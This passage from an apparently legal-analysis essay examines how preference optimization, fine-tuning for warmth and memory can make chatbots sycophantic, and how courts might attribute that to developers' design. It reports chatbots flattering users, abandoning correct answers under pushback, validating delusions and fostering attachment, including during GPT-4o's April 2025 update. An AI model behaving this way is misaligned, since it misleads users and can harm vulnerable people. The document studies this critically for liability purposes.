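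## Establishing how training produced the behaviour

Once a case survives a motion to dismiss, the plaintiff has to prove what the complaint alleged. A transcript shows what the chatbot wrote but not what made it likely to write that, so the plaintiff needs an expert witness. The expert would have to show that the version the user talked to had a general tendency to flatter, that something in its development produced the tendency, and that the replies in the transcript are examples of it.

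The second of these is the hardest to prove, and a plaintiff who answers it imprecisely can lose the case. If the flattery came from the example conversations used in supervised fine-tuning, a plaintiff who proposes a better reward model as the safer design is proposing the wrong fix. Most of the material the expert needs is on the developer's servers, including checkpoints, the copies of the model that engineers save after each stage of training.

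### From comparisons to scores

A rater might have to choose between two replies to the man who has stopped taking his blood-pressure tablets, one congratulating him and the other telling him to ring his doctor. The developer has to turn many such choices into scores.

The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assumes that each reply has a score, and that the chance of a rater preferring one reply to another depends only on the gap between their scores. If p is the probability that raters prefer the first reply, then

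gap = ln(p / (1 − p))

where ln is the natural logarithm. A 50% preference gives a gap of zero, and the gap widens as raters become more unanimous. The developer trains the reward model to give scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* points out that the reward model can learn to favour agreement only from comparisons in which one reply endorses the user's mistake and the other corrects it, so an expert would look at those first. Data covering both sides of a debate equally will still teach agreement if raters prefer whichever reply endorses the view in the user's message.

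### From scores to behaviour

Without any limit, training against the reward model could push the chatbot into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. The penalty is a constant, β, multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The model that best balances reward against penalty has a known form:

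π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

- x is the user's message, together with any earlier conversation, and y is a possible reply.
- π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives reply y to message x. The starting model, or reference model, is usually the one that supervised fine-tuning produced.
- π*(y|x) is the probability that the ideally trained model gives that reply.
- r(x,y) is the reward model's score for the reply.
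- β sets the strength of the penalty. A smaller β lets the model move further from its starting point.
- exp is the exponential function, so exp(2) means e², with e ≈ 2.718.
- ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing by the total over all replies makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Training thus multiplies each reply's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. (Lawyers comparing documents should check the notation, because *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* uses β for the inverse of this quantity, so that a larger β there means stronger training.)

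Suppose raters prefer the congratulating reply 55% of the time. The reward gap is ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.20. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of that reply by exp(0.20/0.1) = e² ≈ 7.4. If the starting model was equally likely to give either reply, the trained model congratulates the man about 88% of the time, well above the 55% rate at which raters preferred that reply.

The result depends heavily on β and on the starting model:

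| β | Odds multiplied by | Congratulating reply after training, if it started at 50% | If it started at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 55% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 60% | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 88% | 7% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 98% | 36% |

With β = 1 and even starting odds, the model only reproduces the raters' preference. If 55% of raters prefer the correction, then with β = 0.1 the congratulating reply falls from 50% to about 12%. Preference optimization with β below 1 therefore exaggerates whatever slant the comparisons contain, whether that slant is towards flattery or correction.

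This example is idealized. A real chatbot chooses among a vast number of replies, not two. The example also assumes that the replies differ only in agreeableness, that the Bradley–Terry model describes raters correctly, that the reward model has learned their preferences perfectly, and that training reaches the exact optimum. Even if corrections score higher on average, a few flattering replies with extremely high scores can outweigh them when β is small. An expert could use the formula to show that the mechanism is plausible, but would need experiments to show that it operated in a particular model.

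### What raters prefer

A 55% preference is realistic. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies from an Anthropic preference dataset on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They estimated how much each feature, with the others held equal, changed the chance that a rater preferred a reply. The largest effects were about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although raters also favoured truthful replies.

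Sharma and colleagues also found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. This shows that the behaviour was common but not where it came from, because all five assistants had been trained on human feedback. In their closest test of the cause, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased as they optimized replies harder against the reward model behind Claude 2.

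*From Preference Data to Personalization*, by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026), has since qualified the finding about raters. Because agreement is often the right response, the researchers also graded whether the user's claim deserved it. In Anthropic's dataset, raters chose the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The rest were ties. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

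Meta makes chatbots and so has an interest in this conclusion, but some of its team's figures would help a plaintiff. When a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the more agreeable reply had an advantage of 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but a disadvantage of 2.3 points in Community Alignment. Because these results differ so much, public datasets can't establish what raters rewarded at OpenAI or Google. The expert would need those companies' own comparisons and the instructions they gave their raters.

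The next thing to examine is the reward model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* reports a test of public reward models on factual questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer or disputed the model's own. For each question, the researchers generated 64 replies that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made the output more sycophantic on questions where agreement scored higher and less sycophantic on the others, as the theory predicts. Correction scored higher on most questions, so the overall effect on a chatbot depends on what its users ask.

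The paper also conjectures that the slant will be worst when the same person writes the message and rates the replies, because that person may share the message's misconception. A developer that trains on its own users' thumbs-up ratings collects its data this way. The conjecture is untested so far, but a plaintiff's expert might want to pursue it.

### Reversing the preferences

The most direct evidence that preference optimization can cause sycophancy comes from an experiment that reversed the preferences while keeping the prompts and replies the same. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied OLMo 3, whose developers publish its training data and checkpoints. The model's preference stage uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains it directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies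 and needs no separate reward model. The researchers asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that the model could answer correctly, then objected to its answers in 11 different wordings. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% of the time after DPO.

OLMo 3's developers had made about half of the pairs by having a large model and a small model answer the same prompt, then treating the large model's reply as the preferred one. When Blank and colleagues trained a model on these pairs alone, its sycophancy rate was 35%. When they swapped the labels so that the small model's replies were preferred, the rate was 0.6%. The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. Across 15 such pairings of models, the ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates was a good predictor of how sycophantic the newly trained model became.

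Swapping the labels also reversed every other difference between the large and small models, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of preferring agreement. Human raters didn't judge these pairs either. But the experiment does show that changing only the preferences can determine whether a model gives in.

Reading the training data would not have revealed this. Only 11 examples in the whole preference dataset involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model wrongly giving in. The preferred replies agreed with the user slightly less often than the rejected ones did (5.9% against 6.4%). The sycophancy remained even after a detection method was used to find and remove up to 60,000 suspect examples. A plaintiff may therefore find no flattering conversations in discovery, and a developer can truthfully testify that it checked its data for flattery without showing that the data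 were harmless.

### Sycophancy before preference optimization

Developers can point to contrary evidence from 2022, when Perez and colleagues found that large models already agreed with users' stated opinions after pretraining alone, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. But when a researcher writing as nostalgebraist reran one of the tests in 2023 on OpenAI's base models, which had only been pretrained, they found little or no sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) recounts both findings.

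Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, make the fullest case that the behaviour originates before preference optimization. They tested three open models, including OLMo 3, after each stage of training. Three tests measured whether a model gives up a correct answer under pressure, echoes the user's opinions, and spares the user's feelings when giving advice. Preference optimization raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference optimization. On the advice test, OLMo 3 scored 53% as a base model, 84% after supervised fine-tuning and 88% after preference optimization.

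Yang and colleagues then looked for the source in the data. Supervised fine-tuning used between 7 and 43 times as many examples as preference optimization. In all three models, the four datasets that most strongly activated an internal pattern linked to sycophancy came from supervised fine-tuning. This is only limited help to a developer, because somebody at the company chose those datasets. Yang and colleagues suggest that developers' decisions about data may be more responsible than human preferences.

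They also acknowledge a gap in the argument. Leading commercial models generated many of the fine-tuning examples, and those models had already been through preference optimization, so raters' preference for agreement could have entered through those examples.

Two studies measured how much preference optimization raised sycophancy under pushback in the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3. Blank and colleagues found an increase of 20 points, and Yang and colleagues found an increase of 3.3. Blank and colleagues asked multiple-choice questions and told the model to give only its answer, while Yang and colleagues asked maths and medical questions and pushed back with increasingly forceful rebuttals. Opposing experts could each cite a competent experiment on the same model. A court should give more weight to the test that better resembles the user's own conversations.

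Part of the disagreement disappears if sycophancy is two behaviours. Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five model families. When the question included a claim, such as "I think the answer is B", even the base models shifted towards it, and they shifted further if the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. When the user objected after the model had answered, base models mostly kept their answers, but the released versions abandoned more than half of their low-confidence answers. Deference to a claim therefore seems to begin in pretraining, while abandoning an answer after an objection seems to begin in post-training, which covers all the later stages of training.

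Models trained in similar stages can behave quite differently. In the Tülu 3 family, the tendency to give in to users was strongest after supervised fine-tuning, and preference optimization reduced it. In OLMo 2, it grew at every stage. When the user proposed a specific wrong answer, OLMo 2 abandoned all the answers it had held most firmly, while the released version of Qwen2.5 abandoned about a quarter. Proof that a developer used RLHF therefore establishes very little about how its chatbot behaves.

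The experiments on training stages used fairly small models and brief exchanges, mostly about facts, whereas the lawsuits concern much larger models and conversations that lasted months.

### Training for warmth

Sycophancy can also be a by-product of training for something else. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took 3,667 chatbot replies and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style without changing their meaning. They fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies. They used no raters or reward model.

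On factual and medical questions, the warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average than the originals'. The difference was 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief, and 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. The researchers also trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold style, and those models did about as well as the originals or better. So fine-tuning alone did not cause the increase in errors, although the warm and cold replies may have differed in more than warmth. Most of the warm models did as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics.

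A developer in this position could honestly say that it wanted a friendly chatbot and never rewarded agreement. The expert would then have to trace the sycophancy to the friendliness, probably by the same kind of comparison of warm and cold versions. Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that every way of making a model warm also makes it sycophantic.

There is much less evidence on attachment-fostering behaviour. *Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 30,000 conversations with companion chatbots that users had posted on Reddit, and found that the chatbots closely mirrored users' emotions. But users chose which conversations to post, and the study had no second version of any chatbot for comparison. The mirroring could have come from the reward, from novels in the pretraining data, or from a system prompt describing a devoted partner. *Harmful Traits of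 AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) lists training data, training objectives and commercial incentives as possible causes of such traits, but presents them as hypotheses to test. The experiments on training stages measured agreement, not affection, so an expert in an attachment case would probably have to run new ones.

### Isolating each cause

To isolate a cause, the expert has to change one component and keep the others fixed.

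| Possible cause | Comparison that would isolate it | A published result |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Two models with different pretraining text and identical later training. Testing the base model alone is a cheaper substitute | Base models defer to claims but mostly keep their answers under pushback (Yao and colleagues) |
| Fine-tuning examples | One base or starting model, fine-tuned on different examples | Warmer examples added 7.4 points of error (Ibrahim and colleagues) |
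| Reward | One starting checkpoint and one set of prompts, with different preferences | Caving in at 35%, or 0.6% with the labels reversed (Blank and colleagues) |
| System prompt | One finished model and the same messages, with different system prompts | Instructions to be warm had weaker and less consistent effects than warmth training (Ibrahim and colleagues) |
| Memory | One finished model and the same messages, with and without stored facts about the user | A user profile added 7 points of inappropriate agreement (Bhattacharjee and colleagues) |

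The memory result is an average over 14 models, with the profile placed directly before the user's question. Earlier conversation that revealed someone's personality also increased inappropriate agreement, even when the conversation came from a different person. A long stretch of neutral analytical text slightly reduced inappropriate agreement, so the length of the conversation did not cause the increase.

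Some developers have an AI judge grade the replies, so the reward depends partly on the judge's written instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model under judges whose instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The model agreed inappropriately 2.95 points more often than it did under judges whose instructions played those values down. The researchers had chosen values likely to have this effect; among values picked at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. The effect is modest, but because somebody wrote the grading instructions down, they are easier to put before a jury than a rater's taste.

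Comparisons that test the effect of system prompts or memory cost little because they need only the finished model. Testing the effect of the reward requires training a model again, which may cost more than any plaintiff could afford. An expert might instead compare the developer's saved checkpoints, or repeat the training on a smaller model and argue that the result also applies to the full-size one.

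For an individual user, the expert could replay the conversation up to just before a flattering reply and have the model answer many times, because a chatbot can answer the same message differently each time. If it flatters the user in 80 of 100 replays with the user's stored memories and in 30 of 100 without them, memory accounts for much of the flattery at that point in the conversation. But causes can depend on each other. The memories may matter only because preference optimization trained the model to please whoever they describe, so the causes' shares may not add up to 100%.

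### Approval and time spent

In the formula for the trained model, r can be any score. Training produces a model that people rate highly if r measures how highly they rate a reply, and one that keeps them talking if r measures how long they stay or whether they come back the next day.

The targets of high user ratings and long conversations can conflict. Suppose a woman asks at midnight whether to send her boss an angry email. A reply that advises her to sleep on it may get a high rating but end the conversation, while one that asks what else her boss has done may get a lower rating but keep her talking for another hour.

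Plaintiffs in the social media cases accused the companies of deliberately maximising use. A chatbot plaintiff making the same accusation can't prove it by showing that the developer trained for approval. The studies by Sharma, Blank and their colleagues concern which of two replies a person or procedure prefers. They don't show that any developer rewarded long conversations.

Training on users' own ratings is still training for approval. Williams and colleagues studied this kind of training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), and Ibrahim and colleagues cite that paper among the evidence that such optimization can make a model seem more helpful while it becomes less accurate. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* refers to public accounts that attribute lapses in deployed models, such as OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, to too much weight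 on short-term preferences, which are also a form of approval.

Some developers have openly trained chatbots for engagement. Knox and colleagues cite XiaoIce, a companion chatbot with millions of users, whose makers explicitly optimized it for engagement metrics. This example shows that such training is possible, but it does not show that OpenAI or Google did the same.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that preference optimization makes models good at winning approval for the next reply, and that usage-based pricing and retention goals add pressure to keep users engaged. The first claim follows from how the method works. The second is plausible, but they don't show that any company built retention into its training, and a motive to keep people talking doesn't prove that a developer trained its model to do so.

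Direct proof would be a reward that included session length, return visits or something similar. A company could also let engagement shape its chatbot without including it in the reward. It might train several versions to win approval, try each on a share of its users, and release the one that brought the most people back. The experiments on picking the highest-scoring reply showed that choosing the top scorer from several candidates can shift behaviour much as training does. A plaintiff should therefore ask for the training code, the results of such trials and the company's reasons for choosing one version over another.

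## Attributing the behaviour to the developer's design

A developer can accept the plaintiff's expert's finding that preference optimization taught a chatbot to flatter its users and still deny that the flattery is part of its design. The developer will argue that a design defect is a flaw in a product's intended plan, and that nobody at the company planned the flattery or wrote code that causes it.

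### The argument that nobody designed it

An automated search finds the values of a language model's parameters. Nobody chooses them individually, the way an engineer chooses the width of a loader's base. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan describes the parameters produced by pretraining as "discovered rather than designed".

Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, accepts that some complaints about chatbots concern design. If a system prompt told the model to put great weight on pleasing the user, that would plausibly be part of the design. But the system prompt might be faultless, and the plaintiff might complain instead that the company tested the model too little and missed a hidden tendency to flatter. Under California's risk-benefit instruction, the jury would consider the feasibility, cost and disadvantages of an alternative design. Ramakrishnan thinks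 this would confuse jurors, because the plaintiff is objecting to how the company worked, which an ordinary negligence instruction covers directly.

*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) makes a related objection, that when AI systems act with some independence, their emergent actions weaken the causal link to any human decision and make it doubtful that the manufacturer could have foreseen the harm. The objection is more persuasive for a single bizarre act than for flattery, because a tendency that appears across thousands of conversations is easier to trace to a decision, as the experiment that reversed the preference labels showed.

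Some scholars treat unpredictability as a reason for more liability. As Ramakrishnan recounts, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that negligence law can't cover emergent behaviour that current science can't predict or prevent, because no reasonable precaution would have stopped it. Weil therefore favours strict liability. Ramakrishnan replies that a company can be negligent simply for releasing a model with a large risk that the company can't control.

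### What the developer did choose

Hilbert (2026) makes the fullest recent argument on the other side in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*. Hilbert, a communication scholar at the University of California, Davis, starts from the fact that machine learning can't begin until a person has specified an objective. People then choose the data, the system prompt, the audience and the safeguards. Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. The maker of a die chooses how many sides it has and how evenly they are balanced, but not how any roll comes out.

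The developer of a flattering chatbot decided to reward approval, chose whose approval to collect, and set the weight of each signal in the reward. It also set β, the strength of the limit on how far training can move the model. Those settings determined how much training would exaggerate the raters' preferences, whether or not anyone at the company predicted the result. The developer then chose which tests to run and whether to release the model.

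*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) calls fine-tuning and RLHF "substantive, value-laden interventions", rather than a filter on top of a neutral model. Sharkey (2024), in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, argues that product liability law can handle systems that learn. She thinks a plaintiff could cite developers' choices about training settings, data cleaning and testing.

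Engineers also find designs by automated search. In 2006 NASA flew small antennas whose bent-wire shape a computer had found by trial and error. Nobody drew that shape, but it was still the antenna's design, because engineers had set the requirements, tested the result and decided to fly it.

Hilbert's argument covers every output, which is a weakness. If every output traces back to human choices, tracing one back can't distinguish a design defect from a freak accident. Hilbert therefore grades responsibility by how specifically someone intended the output. For emergent behaviour, Hilbert asks whether the harm belonged to a foreseeable category and whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced it. Courts already ask those questions in design cases, so attributing the behaviour to the design lets the case reach a jury but doesn't decide it.

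A plaintiff also does not need Hilbert's language of intention. Under *Barker*, a manufacturer that intended no harm and took every precaution can still be liable for its design. It is enough that the company chose the process and approved the result.

This also answers much of Ramakrishnan's objection. A design claim can allege that the released model flattered users more than another feasible model would have, however much testing the company did. His objection holds where no different model would have helped, for example if the company's staff failed to review conversations that its software had flagged. That complaint is about conduct, and negligence law suits it better.

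Plaintiffs need to keep a complaint about poor testing separate from one about bad design. In *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), a California appeals court held that a jury could not find that General Motors had designed its Blazer negligently and also find that the design wasn't defective. A plaintiff who presents poor testing and bad design as the same complaint could therefore lose both claims at once.

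### Rollovers and side effects

Off-road vehicles roll over more easily than ordinary cars, though no manufacturer wants them to. The vehicle in *Denny v. Ford* was a Bronco II that rolled over when its driver braked hard to avoid a deer. No single part of a vehicle causes a rollover. The tendency comes from how its dimensions combine. As a rough approximation that ignores tyres and suspension, a vehicle starts to tip when its sideways acceleration, as a multiple of gravity, reaches

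T / 2h

where T is the distance between the left and right wheels and h is the height of the centre of gravity. With wheels 1.4 metres apart and a centre of gravity 0.7 metres up, the vehicle tips at 1.0 times gravity. If the centre of gravity is at 0.5 metres, it tips at 1.4. An engineer who raises the body to clear rocks makes a rollover more likely, whatever the engineer had in mind.

The plaintiffs in *Denny* blamed the Bronco II's instability on its high centre of gravity and narrow track. Ford answered that off-road driving required those features. The two sides disagreed about whether the design's benefits justified its danger, and the jury agreed with Ford on the strict liability claim. The instability was part of the design even though nobody had wanted it.

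The comparison isn't perfect, because an engineer can calculate T/2h from the drawings before anyone builds the vehicle, while nobody can tell from a list of reward signals whether a chatbot will tend to flatter. A medicine is a closer comparison, because chemists choose a molecule for one effect and have to test it to learn what else it does. In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), the California Supreme Court exempted prescription drugs from strict liability for their design because it feared that liability would make useful medicines scarce or expensive, not because side effects fall outside a drug's design. A chatbot developer that wanted the same exemption would have to show that its product deserves similar protection.

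Negligence law also covers side effects. Ramakrishnan cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a company breaches its duty of care if it markets a drug it knows or should know is too harmful for anyone to use.

Car cases also suggest that a court can attribute a chatbot's behaviour to its developer's design without finding the responsible line of code. Courts judge carmakers by their policies, their release decisions and the fatality rates of their vehicles. Ramakrishnan argues that a court does not need to untangle a machine-learning algorithm, just as it does not need neuroscience to judge a careless driver.

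### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI explained its April 2025 update in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and, a few days later, in the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). A lawyer can use the two accounts to separate what people decided from what happened without anyone deciding it.

OpenAI put GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness over the next year. For each update, engineers test many small changes separately and then combine them. The training reward combines several signals, such as whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. In its longer account, OpenAI acknowledges that its choice of signals, and how much each one counts, "shapes the behavior we get at the end of training". This acknowledgement gives a plaintiff a strong reply to the claim that nobody designed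 the behaviour.

OpenAI's April update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It says users' ratings can favour agreeable replies. It also saw cases in which memory made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

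Before the release, OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of questions generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of OpenAI's pre-launch tests specifically measured it.

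The company then had to decide whether to hold the update back because of the testers' impressions. It released the update because the users in the trial had responded well, and afterwards wrote that "this was the wrong call."

OpenAI rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see the problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

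| Step | Was it a decision? |
|---|---|
| Adding the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal | Yes |
| Setting how much each signal counted | Yes |
| The primary signal losing influence | No. It was a side effect of the combined changes |
| Launching without a test for sycophancy | Unclear. Staff had discussed the risk, but OpenAI doesn't describe anyone deciding against a test |
| Testers' misgivings and good A/B results | No. This was evidence that the company had to weigh |
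| Releasing the update | Yes, in OpenAI's own description |
| The flattering replies | No |
| Changing the system prompt and rolling back | Yes |

OpenAI chose the reward and decided to release the model, though nobody there decided that it should flatter people. In the shorter account, OpenAI attributes the flattery partly to having designed ChatGPT's default personality to be useful and supportive, and notes that such qualities "can have unintended side effects". Similarly, an off-road vehicle's instability is a side effect of its ground clearance.

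Both accounts are OpenAI's own, written within days of an embarrassing failure. OpenAI called its diagnosis an "early assessment" and published no reward weights or experiments. It also shifted its emphasis from too much focus on short-term feedback in the first account to a combination of several changes in the second. A plaintiff would want the training records, and ideally a version of the model trained without the thumbs signal, to check whether that signal mattered as much as the accounts imply.

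Whether a jury would hear about the rollback depends on the court. Federal courts generally don't allow evidence of a repair made after an injury to prove that the product was defective. California's state courts allow it in strict liability cases under *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974).

The faulty version was in use for less than a week, so it can't explain what GPT-4o did before or afterwards. Adam Raine, a teenager whose parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, died on 11 April, two weeks before the update. According to Stanford Law School's *Designed to Agree*, the user in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI* asked ChatGPT about her lawyer's letter roughly a year after a January 2024 settlement, probably also before the update. OpenAI described the version it restored as "more balanced", but that doesn't mean it was free of sycophancy. Plaintiffs whose conversations took place at other times need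 evidence about the versions they used.

### Design defect or manufacturing defect?

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, discourages sycophancy. A developer could therefore argue that a chatbot's flattery is a manufacturing defect and that the design claim fails.

Arguing that the behaviour departed from the intended design is risky for the developer, because a manufacturing defect is usually easier for the plaintiff to prove than a design defect. The plaintiff wouldn't have to offer an alternative design or show that the risks outweighed the benefits. This might help a Texas plaintiff who had no expert on safer chatbots.

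The argument that this behaviour is a manufacturing defect probably fails. Ramakrishnan thinks that a chatbot's egregious misbehaviour, such as validating a psychotic user's false beliefs, fits better under design defect because it affects the whole product line. *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability*, a guide by the law firm McCarter & English, warns that the two kinds of defect are often hard to tell apart in AI.

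A defect can appear in many copies of a product and still be a manufacturing defect. If a factory makes ten thousand weak axles from a bad shipment of steel, each has a manufacturing defect because the drawings called for stronger steel. For a chatbot, the court therefore has to ask which of the developer's documents or files corresponds to the drawings.

The Model Spec is a poor candidate for the design specification against which a manufacturing defect is measured. Ford's specifications set out how to build an axle, and an inspector could check an axle against them. A policy against flattery describes a result the company hopes for, like a carmaker's statement that its vehicles should be stable. If falling short of such a goal were a manufacturing defect, almost every design defect would be one, since companies don't aim to hurt their customers. The developer's best reply is that it uses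 the document in training, which makes the document more than a statement of hopes. Even so, the company tests, approves and copies the finished file of parameters, so every user of that version gets the same file and the same tendency to flatter.

Manufacturing defects are still possible. A company might approve one version and serve another by mistake, or a fault might corrupt the model file on some of its servers. An engineer could find either problem by comparing what users received with what the company approved.

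Two copies of the same model have the same chance of producing a terrible reply, whereas an engineer who compares an exploded soda bottle with a sound one will find a difference. This undermines another argument developers may make, that because a chatbot can answer the same message differently each time, one terrible reply is like the one bottle in ten thousand that explodes.

Because the tendency is in every copy, an expert can test any copy of the version the plaintiff used and draw conclusions about the plaintiff's copy. For the same reason, a finding against a model's design affects everyone who uses it, including the many who are happy with it, whereas a finding that one bottle was defective does not affect the other bottles. This is a good reason to weigh a design's benefits before condemning it.

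### How strongly the behaviour belongs to the developer

Hilbert's idea is to grade responsibility by how specifically someone chose the behaviour. This suggests the following order of attribution, from strongest to weakest, although no court has adopted it.

1. **A scripted persona or feature.** A company's system prompt describes a devoted girlfriend, and the chatbot tells a user that it loves him. An employee wrote that instruction, so the company can't plausibly disown the result.
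2. **A known side effect, knowingly released.** Tests show that a new version endorses users' delusions more often than the old one did, and managers release it anyway because people like it. Ramakrishnan suggests that such knowledge could justify punitive damages.
3. **An untested side effect.** The company changes the reward and never measures flattery. The April update is near the top of this category, since staff had discussed the risk and heard misgivings but had not tested for it.
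4. **An effect that arises only in one user's long conversation.** The model behaves well in ordinary tests, but after several months it agrees with everything that one man tells it.
5. **A change made by another company.** A business takes a well-behaved model and trains it to be clingy.

Courts should be wary of treating an untested side effect much more leniently than a known one. Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of lawsuits already discourages developers from investigating their models' risks, because the results can become evidence against them. If not knowing about a side effect also made it harder to attribute to the developer's design, developers would gain even more by not testing. Strict liability reduces this problem, since the model is equally dangerous whether or not anyone tested it, but doesn't eliminate it, because proof of knowledge can still raise the damages.

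Long conversations are the hardest case. Sidley's *Product Liability Considerations for AI-Enabled Medtech* (2024) explains that a product must generally already be defective when it leaves the manufacturer, and the law firm sees a difficulty when AI changes the product later. But a chatbot's parameters normally stay fixed during a conversation, and only the text and any stored memories change. The question is therefore whether the model already tended to drift in long conversations when it was released.

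*Designed to Agree* proposes a test that could help answer this. A tester gives the chatbot the same facts twice, hinting in one version at the conclusion the user wants. The chatbot's assessment should stay the same. The tester then changes a fact that ought to matter, such as whether the user signed a release, and checks that the assessment changes. *Designed to Agree* recommends repeating this over whole conversations, because a chatbot may pass the test on one question and still drift as the conversation continues.

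If the drift appears with many simulated users, it is a property of the released model, and the developer failed to test for it. The developer can fairly attribute the drift to the user if it appears only after that user spent weeks instructing the chatbot to play an obedient prophet and getting round its safeguards. Hilbert would ask whether the user's instructions dominated the output and whether the safeguards were reasonable.

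The test in Stanford Law School's essay can show that a model defers to users' wishes, but not why. It therefore doesn't support the essay's conclusion that ChatGPT gave the user in *Nippon Life* the answer she wanted "by design". Nippon also alleges that OpenAI intentionally programmed ChatGPT to keep people talking so that OpenAI could collect training data. To prove that, Nippon would need evidence of what OpenAI rewarded ChatGPT for during training.

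Unlike a carmaker, a chatbot developer also keeps control of its product after release, as the April rollback showed. The law firm McGuireWoods suggests that continuous updates give courts plausible grounds to require companies to add warnings and safety features as evidence of harm accumulates. A developer that learned about drift in long conversations and left the model unchanged would have made a new decision of its own.

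### When another company changes the model

Several companies may help make one chatbot. One might train the model, another might train it further on its own examples, and a third might write the system prompt and sell the app. *Six misconceptions about large language models* uses DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model whose parameters anyone can download, to show how one starting point can lead to systems with very different values, depending on who controls the later training and deployment.

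Suppose a companion-app company downloads an open model that rarely flatters users, trains it on romantic dialogue and instructs it to discourage users from leaving. The app company designed that behaviour, and the original developer can argue that its model was sound when it was released. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* notes that product liability law generally limits a manufacturer's responsibility for later modifications it could not reasonably have foreseen. That defence would be much weaker if the developer had advertised the model for companion apps.

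If the original model was already sycophantic and the app company only gave it a name and a voice, the model's developer and the app company could both be liable. A commercial seller is responsible for a defective product even if somebody else made it, and the maker of a component is responsible if the component itself is defective. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway let a claim against Google go ahead on the theory that Google was a component maker. An expert can often separate the two companies' contributions by running the original and modified models on the same messages.

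Product liability may not cover a developer that gives its model away. Ramakrishnan argues that it almost certainly doesn't apply to an open release without commercial motive, although negligence law still does. Whether product liability applies is less certain if a company releases a free model to promote something else it sells.

Damages are difficult to divide when each company's part is hard to measure. Hilbert suggests borrowing from American environmental law, under which each company that contributed to a polluted site is liable for its share of the cleanup unless it proves otherwise. The European Union has already dealt with part of the problem, since its new Product Liability Directive covers companies that substantially modify an AI system, according to K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026).

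### California's AB 316

California bars the most direct version of the argument that nobody designed the behaviour. Under *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI alleged to have caused harm may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The word "modified" extends the rule to businesses like the companion-app company. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted" and notes that it took effect on 1 January 2026.

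The legislators acted mostly as a precaution. The California Senate Rules Committee's official analysis of the bill, *AB 316* (2025), found no defendant that had used the defence successfully. It cited a failed attempt by Air Canada, whose chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

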